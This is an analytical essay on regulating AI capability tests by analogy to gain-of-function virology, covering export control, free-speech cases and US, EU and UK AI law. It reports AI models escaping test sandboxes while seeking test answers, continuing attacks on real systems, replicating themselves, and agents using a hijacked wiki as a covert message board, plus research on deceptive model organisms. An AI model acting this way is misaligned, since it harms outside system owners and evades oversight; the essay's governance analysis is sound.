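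An author might try to avoid the problem by publishing in a journal inside the EU, which van der Bruggen said should not formally need a licence. But readers elsewhere would see the online version within minutes, and neither Dutch court considered this situation. The courts also didn't settle what a scientist may say at a foreign conference. Fouchier stopped discussing the disputed details in public during the argument, although he had already presented his first results in Malta.

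It is also unclear who counts as the exporter of a paper. Charatsis points out that an author may send a manuscript to an editor in one country, who then sends it to reviewers in others. Each transfer could be an export, but the regulation does not specify whether the author, the editor or both would be responsible.

American law avoids most of this by exempting manuscripts that authors submit for open publication. The current wording took effect in 2016 and covers sharing manuscripts with editors, reviewers and co-authors abroad. The exemption reflects a 1985 presidential directive, under which the government should leave fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible and classify it if national security requires control.

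But researchers can lose the American exemption by being cautious. If they agree with an agency to keep part of the method secret, they have accepted a restriction, so the unpublished part may become subject to export control. *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits* (2018) warns that researchers could then need a licence even to discuss that part with someone outside the United States. A team that published everything would not need one. The plan for the bird flu papers ran into export law because the board had asked the scientists to keep part of their methods secret.

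In 2015 the State Department proposed closing a similar gap in its separate rules for military technology. Under the proposal, information posted without permission would not have counted as being in the public domain, so nobody could have escaped control by publishing it. The department left the change out of the revised rules it issued in 2016.

Enemark suggests a middle option for European governments, between refusing a licence and allowing full publication. A scientist would first get a permit to have a foreign journal review the paper. If the reviewers found it sound but the government considered publication too risky, the scientist would name the people abroad who needed the findings, and the government would license export to those people alone. The government would also send the findings to every member of the Biological Weapons Convention, to show that it was not hiding a weapons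 programme.

The proposal would remove some of the legal obstacles that defeated the American plan, but recipients could still pass the findings on. Sending the findings to every member government would also give them to states that export control might be meant to exclude. Enemark accepts that some information would leak but argues that the permit would prevent some, and possibly most, of the spread that publication would cause.

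### The American limit on censorship

American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, meaning an official order or licensing rule that prevents publication in advance. In 1931 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota law that let judges shut down newspapers, although it suggested that a government at war could stop the press from printing the sailing dates of troopships. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the court refused to stop two newspapers from publishing a history of the Vietnam War. Although the history was classified, the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying a restraint.

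The closest American parallel to the bird flu dispute concerned the hydrogen bomb. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin temporarily barred *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from printing an article about how the weapon works. The writer had used unclassified sources and interviews. The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about nuclear weapons even if a private person works it out. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper published similar information and before an appeals court could rule.

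The case shows that an American judge may stop a technical article if the feared harm is great enough. It is a weak precedent because it was one trial judge's temporary order under a nuclear weapons statute. The government would have needed another legal basis to stop *Science* or *Nature*. It would also have had to explain why a paper its own advisers could not agree on met a standard that the Pentagon Papers had not met.

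Officials have more power over people who have agreed to prepublication review. In 1980 the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writings to the agency before publication. It is less certain that courts will enforce similar conditions in research contracts. In 1991 a federal district court in Washington struck down a contract clause requiring Stanford University to get NIH's approval before publishing preliminary findings from artificial heart research. A scientist who objected to a publication condition under the 2026 gain-of-function policy could cite that decision, but other courts would not have to follow it.

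The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also provides that scientific research "shall be free of constraint", and Fouchier argued that the licence requirement violated academic freedom. Charatsis replies that this freedom has limits and that governments have traditionally made exceptions for security. The Haarlem court's ruling fits that view, but it lost its legal force on appeal.

### The Bernstein case

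The best-known conflict between export control and free speech in the United States began in 1992, when Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish an encryption program he had written. Officials told him he needed a licence because the government classed encryption software as a munition at the time. After he sued in 1995, the department said he could publish his academic paper on the method but still needed a licence for the source code, the human-readable version of the program.

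A district judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech and that the licensing rules for encryption were an unlawful prior restraint. The government then moved encryption to the Commerce Department's export rules, which the judge also rejected in 1997. In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states agreed, two to one. It objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, faced no firm deadline and did not have to defend a refusal in court. The panel limited its reasoning to source code that cryptographers use to exchange ideas, and did not hold that all software is speech.

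The panel's decision in *Bernstein*, often cited as establishing that code is speech, is not binding law. The appeals court withdrew it in September 1999 so that a larger group of judges could hear the case. Before they did, the government changed its rules in January 2000 to let people post encryption source code if they notified officials. The case went back to the district court, which dismissed it in 2003 after the government said it did not intend to enforce the remaining rules against work like Bernstein's. Much as in Fouchier's case, the government had let him publish, so the courts saw no need to decide whether it could have refused.

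In 2000, another federal appeals court ruled more firmly in *Junger v. Daley*, a case brought by an Ohio law professor who wanted to post encryption programs online. It held that the First Amendment protects source code, but added that code also makes computers do things, so judges may have to weigh the programmer's rights against national security. It returned the case to the lower court because the rules had changed.

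These cases protect a paper's text more securely than the software released with it. When the Commerce Department restricted exports of encryption code on disks and websites, it still let people export the same code in a printed book. The free-speech argument would be even weaker for model weights, because nobody can read them as an explanation of an idea.

A government can also keep a company from publishing software for years without a court ruling that the restriction is constitutional. In 2013 the State Department told Defense Distributed, a Texas company, to take down its designs for 3D-printed guns while officials decided whether it needed a licence. The company removed them and later sued. In 2016 a federal appeals court refused to suspend the rules during the lawsuit but did not decide whether they violated the First Amendment. By then people had already copied the files to other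 websites.

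## Does the comparison between gain-of-function research and AI capability tests hold?

Gain-of-function research is closely comparable to training an AI model to be more dangerous, but only loosely comparable to measuring what an existing model can do. Most published tests of self-replication are measurements. AI experiments are also much cheaper to repeat than experiments on viruses, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once it has been released. The rules for biology are therefore more useful as a guide to which experiments to review, and when, than to how to contain them.

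### The argument for the comparison

The argument has three premises:

1. Researchers in both fields learn about a hazard by coming close to it. Virologists found out whether H5N1 could spread through the air between mammals by making a version that did, and Palisade Research found out whether models could replicate by letting them try.
2. Both groups defend their work as preparation. Infectious disease experts used this defence against the 2026 American funding ban, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), and AI testers likewise argue that defenders need warning before a dangerous ability becomes common.
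3. Both can spread what they study, either by accident or by publishing something that others misuse.

Some measures that reduce risk in biology would not reduce it in AI. These premises therefore don't establish that governments should oversee the two kinds of work in similar ways, although people who accept them often conclude this. The first premise is also ambiguous, because "coming close" to a hazard can mean observing it or making it.

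Grinbaum and Adomaitis, two researchers at the French research centre CEA-Saclay, made an early and detailed version of the argument. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2023) proposed treating research on language models as dual-use research of concern. They answered the objection that harmful microbes usually exist in nature, while people build AI systems, by arguing that the airborne H5N1 viruses were artificial too.

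This is a good reply, but it defends comparing gain-of-function research to building language models rather than testing them. Grinbaum and Adomaitis see testing as part of the remedy, and want independent testers to examine models for harmful uses and developers to publish the results alongside the model. Their argument gives little support to restricting the publication of tests, and to some extent counts against it.

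### Measuring a danger and creating one

In virology, the question is whether an experiment makes an organism more dangerous. The equivalent in AI is whether an experiment produces a more dangerous model or tool than existed before, which depends on what the researchers change.

| Kind of experiment | What the researchers change | What exists afterwards | Closest equivalent in virology |
|---|---|---|---|
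| Plain measurement | Nothing in the model; they run it with ordinary tools and count successes | A result | Testing how well a natural virus spreads between animals |
| Strong elicitation without retraining | The prompts, tools and harness | A result and a more capable agent | Finding the conditions in which an unaltered virus spreads best |
| Training for a harmful ability | The model's weights | A more dangerous model that someone could copy | Altering a virus, or selecting variants, until it spreads more easily |

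Merely measuring a model's abilities does not make it more dangerous. If a model passes a test with ordinary tools, anyone who had downloaded it could already have used the same ability. In an online debate among AI safety researchers about "AI gain-of-function", one participant suggested using the term for any research that gives AI systems abilities no sane person would want. Another pointed out that biologists use the term for particular functions, such as a virus's transmissibility or host range. Bacteria engineered to make insulin have also gained a function, but nobody regulates them as a pandemic threat. To use the term as specifically as biologists do, AI researchers would first have to agree on which abilities are dangerous.

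Strong elicitation is harder to classify. The model stays the same but the harness is new, so the added danger depends mainly on whether the team releases the harness. AI developers also train on public code, as a participant in the forum debate noted, so a technique posted online could end up in later models without anyone intending it.

Among capability tests, training a model for a harmful ability most resembles gain-of-function research. Fouchier's team infected one ferret after another until the virus spread through the air. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a developer has a model attempt a task many times and strengthens whatever led to success. Both procedures select for a dangerous trait and produce something that someone could steal or release. OpenAI's experiment on gpt-oss was this kind of test. Training a model to stop refusing requests is a milder case, because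 it mostly exposes abilities the model already has.

Tests of self-replication blur the distinction, because a tester cannot confirm success without a running copy. Palisade did not alter the models it tested, but its longest experiment still put working copies on machines in three countries. The experiment measured the model's ability, and it was also a small, supervised instance of the event that people fear.

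### Would the danger have appeared anyway?

Some participants in the forum debate thought the most important difference was what would happen without the research. A laboratory may create a virus that would otherwise never have existed, but AI companies are building more capable models whether or not anyone tests them for dangerous abilities. If an ability is coming anyway, a test lets people learn about it sooner without adding much to the danger.

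For self-replication this argument is fairly strong, because more capable models were better at copying themselves in the second Fudan study. It is weaker for a model that researchers have trained specifically to do harm, because ordinary developers might never have made one. Virologists use a version of the argument when they say H5N1 could evolve on its own to spread through the air. But nobody knows how likely that is, while the growth of AI abilities is easy to observe.

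Researchers also train models to have bad tendencies. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a proposal by researchers at Anthropic, calls for "in vitro" demonstrations of failures such as an AI system that deceives the people training it. It argues that these are needed because there is barely any strong evidence about the most worrying failures.

When Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued for similar demonstrations, a critic objected that people justify gain-of-function research in the same way. Christiano replied that most such demonstrations involve nothing dangerous that could leak. If a weak model learns to outwit a weak overseer in a laboratory, the world is no less safe.

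He accepted the comparison for riskier experiments, such as training a model on dangerous tasks to see how close it is to mastering them. He would weigh the risks of these experiments against their benefits, and he expected that researchers could often keep the risk fairly low. He feared that without such experiments, AI systems might be able to cause a catastrophe and nobody would have checked. But he expected researchers to underestimate the risks of their own work, because they are attached to it and because the least worried people choose to do it, so he thought it reasonable for outsiders to oversee them.

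Christiano's point about who chooses to do risky work applies especially to open-weight models, because someone working alone on a downloaded model may lack the colleagues who could object at a company or university.

### Containment

Biologists contain dangerous organisms physically, at one of four biosafety levels that specify the rooms, equipment and procedures for handling them. AI testers use a sandbox, an isolated environment on a computer. Containment ought to be easier for them than for biologists when the computer has no network connection, because the model is then unlikely to leak, but researchers who test hacking or self-replication have to give the model something to connect to.

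The July 2026 incident at Hugging Face began in such a test. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from pursuing risky hacking, in order to measure their maximum ability. The test environment had no direct internet access, only a controlled route for installing software. The models found a way through that route because they were looking for the answers to the test. Switching off the filters made the measurement more accurate but left little else to restrain the models once containment failed.

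Other organisations have made simpler mistakes. OpenAI disclosed that Irregular, a company that tests models for it, had misconfigured an environment and given models access to the public internet. *Five Things* (2026), a biosecurity newsletter, describes three incidents at Anthropic, the earliest in April, in which models had internet access during tests that were supposed to be offline. Two of the models kept attacking after seeing evidence that their target was real, and the third stopped unprompted. Two of the three affected organisations reportedly learned of the intrusions only when Anthropic told them in July.

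*Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons*, by the virologist Rasmussen (2026), retells the AI companies' incidents as a satire about leaking virus laboratories. She complains that virologists must follow institutional, local, federal and sometimes international rules, while AI companies regulate themselves and keep having breaches. Biology does have more formal containment rules, but she overstates how tightly virology is controlled in the United States, where many rules depend on federal funding and no single body collects reports of laboratory accidents.

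Containment is also less effective for an open-weight model than for a virus. A high-security laboratory keeps a virus away from a public that does not already have it. A sandbox protects other people from a single test of a downloaded model, but anyone else can run the same model without one.

### Cost and the number of people able to repeat the work

*Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, gives an example of how cheaply someone can now repeat a sensitive AI experiment. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model of genetic sequences, left certain viruses out of its training data as a precaution. Black, an expert in biology, showed in several weeks of work that further training could partly undo this precaution. In March 2026 Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, repeated the work in a weekend with a coding agent,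 for about $760.

Black's team had withheld its dataset, but the agent assembled a similar one from public sources. Lukosiute also had training code that a different team had published in the meantime, so the two efforts were not equally difficult. The retrained model's improvement on viruses it had not been trained on was not statistically significant. The case is good evidence that such work has become easier, but does not show by how much.

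Righetti and colleagues chose a model that would not increase the present danger, because better models were already public. Before publishing, they sent a draft to AI companies, government institutes and biosecurity experts, and offered to delay publication if any of them needed time to respond.

Someone who wants to make a dangerous virus still faces physical obstacles. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* describes a study in which people without expertise had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol when they used an advanced AI model instead of the internet alone. But when 153 people attempted multistage work in a real laboratory, models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to how many completed it. Repeating the experiment in Fouchier's paper would take a laboratory, animals and practical skill, while someone could repeat Palisade's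 main tests on rented computers.

When a test is cheap to repeat, withholding its details is less effective, but publishing them also lets more people act on them. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024), in *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, suggest asking whether an AI ability meaningfully increases the number of people who could cause mass harm. One could also ask how many more people could cause such harm because of a publication. That number is probably close to zero if researchers publish only a headline result, but it could include everyone with suitable hardware if they release a model already trained to do harm.

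### Recall and the speed of defence

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the experimental model involved and restricted researchers' access to it. A laboratory can similarly destroy its stock of a virus. These measures can't contain a virus that is already spreading or a model that is already on thousands of private computers.

A downloaded model does nothing until someone runs it on suitable hardware, while a virus spreads to new hosts by itself. A model that could copy itself to other machines and run there would be more like a virus. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend that evaluators of biological AI give priority to agents that can spread and cause a pandemic, because toxins and non-transmissible pathogens are self-limiting. By the same reasoning, self-replication would be a higher priority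 than abilities that do damage only while a person keeps directing the model.

Defenders can often act on a discovery about software much sooner than on one about a virus. A manufacturer may fix a flaw within days, while a vaccine takes months at best. CSIS reports that AI systems in a US government competition found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches. Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 events from the July intrusion in hours instead of days.

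A test of self-replication is less immediately useful to defenders than the discovery of a particular software flaw, because no manufacturer can patch the general ability of models to copy themselves. Companies can watch for signs of copying, but they need to know what to look for, which is a reason to publish at least some of the method.

### Lessons that transfer

AI researchers have made little use of biologists' experience so far. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that AI safety papers and papers on managing biological risks seldom cite each other. Pannu and colleagues want AI evaluators to learn from the older field, but warn them against simply copying its laboratory methods. Three lessons from that field seem sound.

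The first is to define risky work by its outcome. A rule could cover any experiment likely to produce a model that can install itself on machines its operator does not control, whichever model the researchers start with. The outcome has to be narrow enough to measure. Grinbaum and Adomaitis adapted biology's seven categories so loosely that they replaced a change in a virus's host range with the low cost of using language models. Their criteria classify research on language models in general as dual-use research of concern, so they would not help a reviewer pick out the few dangerous projects. Pannu and colleagues would set thresholds before testing begins and attach a specific response to each, so that nobody has to decide what a result means after seeing it.

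Reviewers should also assess the work before it starts. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends assessing the risks, the safeguards and any safer alternatives before AI-enabled biological research begins, and repeating the review as the work proceeds. In the bird flu dispute, officials had few good options because both teams had already finished their work. An AI test may also harm outsiders itself, and a review of the paper comes too late to prevent that.

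Some American virus research must wait three months for a committee, which would be impractical for an experiment that takes a weekend. Grinbaum and Adomaitis also fear that heavy requirements would burden less established teams most. It would be reasonable to require advance review only for experiments that train a model to be more dangerous or connect a capable one to live networks, and not for tests that just measure what a model can do.

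Finally, governments should not rely on grant conditions alone. These conditions miss part of American virus research and would miss far more AI research, because the leading developers have private money and a $760 experiment can be done without a grant. Canada and Denmark solved this problem in biology with licences that apply to private laboratories. A similar law for AI would be harder to enforce, since inspectors can find unlicensed pathogens in a freezer much more easily than an experiment on a rented computer.

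### Lessons that do not transfer

Lists like those of biological agents would work badly for AI. They are useful in biology because a virus species keeps its identity for years and a scientist has to obtain a physical sample. Pannu and colleagues accept lists of agents for controlling access to whole organisms, but reject them for evaluating AI because they miss new dangers and can make people less watchful. Developers release new open-weight models every few months, and anyone can retrain one and rename it. A model's abilities also depend on its harness, which a list of models would leave out.

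Laboratory containment levels do not transfer to AI tests either, because they depend mainly on the organism. The same AI model may be harmless on a disconnected laptop and dangerous with internet access, stolen passwords and no filters. A tester has to choose precautions for the whole setup, including the task, tools and network.

The reporting duties that accompany biosafety levels are easier to adapt to AI testing. A draft policy that NIH (2026) released for comment in August would require NIH-supported institutions to report any incident at the two highest levels, including a potential exposure, and any loss of containment at any level that could put the community at risk. A comparable rule for AI could require testers to report every time a model reaches a system outside the test, even if it appears to have done no damage, and to notify the system's owner immediately.

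## Which American, European and British rules reach AI capability tests?

No AI law in the United States, the European Union or Britain requires researchers to get permission before they test a downloaded model or publish the results. AI laws in these places mainly apply to the companies that develop models. Outside testers are more likely to break computer-crime law, if a model accesses someone else's computer, or export rules, if they share software or a modified model privately.

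| Rule | Who must comply | Tests of a downloaded model | Effect on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | Developers of the largest models | No duties for the tester | Developers publish safety reports and may redact them |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals | Developers; licensed verifiers under two of them | No licence needed for independent research | Mainly concern developers' and verifiers' reports |
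| American computer-crime law | Everyone | Applies if the model enters someone else's computer | Almost none |
| American export control | Anyone sending controlled items abroad | Published weights are free; unpublished modified ones may not be | May restrict private sharing |
| EU AI Act | Mainly companies that put models on the market | Few duties, unless the tester releases a heavily retrained model | No approval of papers |
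| British computer-misuse law | Everyone | Applies if the model enters someone else's computer | Supplying a hacking tool can be a crime |

### Federal testing without a statute

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, tests advanced models for the American government. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created CAISI and that it still has no statute of its own. CAISI needs a company's cooperation to test an unreleased model, but it can download an open-weight one like anyone else. Hedlin cites CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM 5.2, a Chinese model. CAISI has no authority over tests that other people run.

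Executive Order 14409 keeps the federal approach voluntary but adds a classified government assessment, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. Outside researchers cannot check a classified result or build on it. Companies may face more pressure than the word "voluntary" suggests. Hashim, Irwin and Ford write in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. They also report that a White House task force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. These measures do not affect a university team working with a downloaded model.

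### State laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois has passed one too. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

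The Californian law lets developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify the redactions. Developers therefore initially decide which details of their own tests are too dangerous to publish, but the law gives them no say over other people's papers.

State laws require developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but the definition leaves out many escapes from test environments. The laws generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. California also counts cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a greater catastrophic risk, even if no harm results. A model that left its sandbox and read another company's files, without deceiving its developer or injuring anyone,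 would probably not count.

The laws do not exempt open-weight models. A Chinese company that trained a large enough model and offered it in California could in principle have to comply, but the state would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no office or assets there. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California applies its law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

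### Three bills in Congress

In early December 2026, members of Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which had become law. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a June draft would have done so for three years.

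The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the three. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees, as LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records. Trahan released a summary of a revised version on 19 November and said she would release the full text later. Obernolte has not formally joined the revision.

The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require the largest developers to undergo assessments by federally licensed "independent verification organizations". To get a licence, an applicant would have to prove its independence from the AI industry and submit its benchmarks and methods for approval. It could lose the licence if its methods became obsolete or if models it had verified proved too dangerous. Verifiers would send their reports to the government through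 a secure channel that protects trade secrets. These duties would come with the licence, and the bill's definitions include no category for researchers who test models without one.

Several of the bill's definitions would still matter to outside testers:

- A developer that lends a model to someone mainly for evaluation has not "deployed" it, so the loan would not trigger the duties that come with a release.
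- Releasing the weights of a model that was previously closed is an example of a "substantial modification", which requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk.
- "Loss of control" of a model is a critical safety incident even if it happens during a test. Deception is not one if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it.
- The definition of catastrophic risk leaves out information that the public can already get from a source other than an AI model. If researchers published a dangerous method in full, a model that repeated it might no longer count as a risk under the bill.

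The bill's main duties apply only to organisations that, over three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI. Few university laboratories or non-profit testers, if any, spend that much. On one reading, a university could still become the developer of a "frontier model" by retraining a downloaded model for a few hours, because the bill counts the computing power used for the original training as well as for later changes.

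After the July break-in at Hugging Face, Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's Democratic sponsors, wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Such rules could make tests safer to run, and more directly than a duty to publish a framework does. If they applied only to large developers, they would not cover most of the people who test downloaded models.

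Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Like FRONTIER, it relies on independent verification organisations. For an open-weight model, the review before release would be the last useful opportunity to act. But the requirement would be hard to enforce against a Chinese developer that posts its weights on a server outside the United States.

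The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican and two Democratic sponsors, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. The sponsors are still asking for comments on the text, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

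The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This rule is simple to apply when a company loses control of its own model. But if a university downloads a model, removes its safeguards and lets it escape from a badly built sandbox, most people would blame the university. Unless the final text divides responsibility in such cases, a developer might have to pay for damage caused by a test it never knew about, which would be a strong reason not to release weights.

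### When a test reaches someone else's computer

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, prohibits anyone from intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, whatever model they use. Palisade's researchers could tell a model to break into machines because they had rented and prepared those machines themselves. Telling it to break into a stranger's server would be a crime.

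Accidents are harder to classify. If a model leaves its sandbox and attacks a company the tester had never heard of, prosecutors would struggle to show that the tester intended the access. Courts have not settled whether an attack the tester did not order counts as the tester's intentional act. The victim could still sue for negligence.

Since 2022, the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, take care to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to make such systems safer. It fits capability tests poorly because a self-replication test, for example, measures what a model can do, and any flaw in the target is only a means to that end. The policy also does not bind state prosecutors or prevent civil lawsuits. Testers do not need it if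 they use only machines whose owners have given permission.

### Export control and published weights

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that the department told Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. A foreign researcher testing either model would have lost access.

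The department could not do this to a model that people have already downloaded, because American export rules generally exclude published material. A January 2025 rule would have required licences for the most advanced closed weights but exempted published ones. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind that rule. Khawam argues that controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

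Officials could require a licence before a developer first posts the weights. This would raise the free-speech questions that the encryption cases left open, and it would affect only developers subject to American law. Hedlin similarly opposes an American ban on open-weight models, arguing that it would leave the rest of the world to use Chinese ones.

Export control could also apply to what a tester adds to a downloaded model. If an American team retrains a model to be more dangerous and keeps the new weights private, those weights are not published information, and sending them to a co-author abroad would be an export. Most unlisted items can go to most countries without a licence, but the Commerce Department can notify an organisation that a particular item needs one, as it did with Anthropic.

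A harness that breaks into computers might already need a licence. American rules in force since 2022 cover software specially designed to deliver or control intrusion tools, and the EU and Britain have similar controls. An exception covers many recipients but is narrower for those in China. As with the bird flu papers, these rules generally don't apply to a team that posts its harness publicly, but a team that shares it only with vetted foreign colleagues has to check whether it needs a licence.

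### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties for general-purpose models on their providers, the companies or people that put them on the European market. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold. Providers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

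Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence can skip some of the documentation the Act requires, unless the model poses systemic risk. The Act therefore covers a large Chinese open-weight model on the European market in much the same way as a closed American one.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall order would make a provider take its weights off a website but would not remove copies that others have already downloaded. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a dangerous model, so a test published by outsiders could lead to an official investigation.

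A university that tests a downloaded model has few duties under the EU AI Act because it is not the model's provider. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in 2025, someone who modifies a model generally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training's computing power, which is far more than small-scale retraining uses.

Article 2 of the Act also contains two research exemptions. The first covers models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The second covers research, testing and development on models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". A test of a downloaded model does not fit the second exemption well because the provider has already placed the model on the market. A harness and a modified model that a laboratory builds for one experiment are more likely to fit the first.

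### The dispute over escaped agents

The second exemption is now central to a dispute over the 2026 incidents in which Anthropic's and OpenAI's models attacked outside systems during tests. Some of the incidents were connected to Europe. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* reports that OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki and used it as a covert message board.

By mid-October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption excludes such tests. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

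The lawyers have a reasonable case if the models were unreleased. The exemption explicitly covers testing, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before they reach the market. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and an accidental escape does not easily fit that definition.

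The Commission can cite Article 55, which requires providers to deal with systemic risks that may come from a model's development, sale or use. This duty would mean little if everything before release were exempt. Testers who rely on the exemption must also comply with other EU law. The exemption would not cover tests a company ran on a model it had already released.

The Commission has the better argument about containment, because the harm to outsiders comes from failed containment, not from the research itself. A court could exempt the decision to run a dangerous test and still hold the company to its duties when containment fails. No European court has ruled on the question.

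### A limit on delaying publication

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, deals with publication more directly than the Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise not to sue independent evaluators over good-faith testing if the evaluators meet certain conditions, including following the company's procedure for disclosing weaknesses. That procedure may not delay publication for more than 30 business days unless publishing would materially increase the systemic risk or there is a similarly exceptional reason.

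This mainly helps people who test closed models. The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the French developer Mistral, but no Chinese company.

### Britain

The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government department and has no statutory powers, so it cannot stop a release, review a university's paper or force a company to hand over a model. It tests unreleased closed models by agreement with their developers and can download open ones.

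The institute controls its own publications. In 2024 it announced that it would publish only selected results, leave out proprietary, sensitive and national security information, and keep details of its methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate the tests. Its first results, published in May 2024, identified five models only by colours. Anonymity may persuade companies to share unreleased models, but it prevents readers from learning which model poses the risk. The institute has less reason to anonymise open-weight models, since it can test them without a developer granting access.

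British computer-crime law is stricter than American law about releasing tools. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 prohibits unauthorised access, and since 2008 it has also been an offence, punishable by up to two years in prison, to supply a program believing that someone is likely to use it to commit a computer crime. A British team that posted a harness for breaking into servers would therefore have to consider who might use it. By contrast, EU law requires member states to punish the supply of hacking tools only if the supplier intends a crime.

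Under their guidance on separating security tools from criminal ones, prosecutors should consider whether a tool has legitimate uses, and whether the supplier gave it to a closed, vetted group of professionals or posted it openly. A British team that wanted to share a hacking harness with foreign colleagues would therefore have to consider both criminal law, which favours restricted sharing, and export control, which favours open publication.

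Parliament passed the 1990 act without a specific defence for good-faith security research. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was working on one. As with the American policy, a defence written for people who look for security flaws might not cover people who measure what an AI model can do.

### The developers' own thresholds

Developers' own policies matter legally because the Californian law requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but largely lets them choose the thresholds. Anthropic and OpenAI have both reduced the role of autonomous replication in their frameworks.

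Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally treated autonomous replication as a reason to apply its third level of safeguards, ASL-3. Air and colleagues report that version 2.0, from 2024, made replication a "checkpoint" that did not require ASL-3, and that version 3.0, from 2026, removed it from the ASL-3 thresholds. In 2024 Anthropic explained that reaching the checkpoint would lead to more testing and faster work on stronger safeguards. It also added a separate threshold for models that could automate AI research.

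OpenAI moved replication from a tracked category to a research category in the second version of its Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025. Only tracked categories can delay a release. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, beyond what people could already do, and either sudden or irreversible. Research categories cover abilities that do not meet all these criteria but still need study. Some need better threat models before anyone can measure them rigorously, and others matter mainly because they could weaken existing safeguards.

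This makes some sense for closed models, which would have to steal their own weights before they could replicate, and OpenAI still tracks the hacking skills that would take. But the argument that replication is hard to measure is weaker now that Palisade has run hundreds of end-to-end attempts and published the counts. The argument about theft also does not apply to open-weight models.

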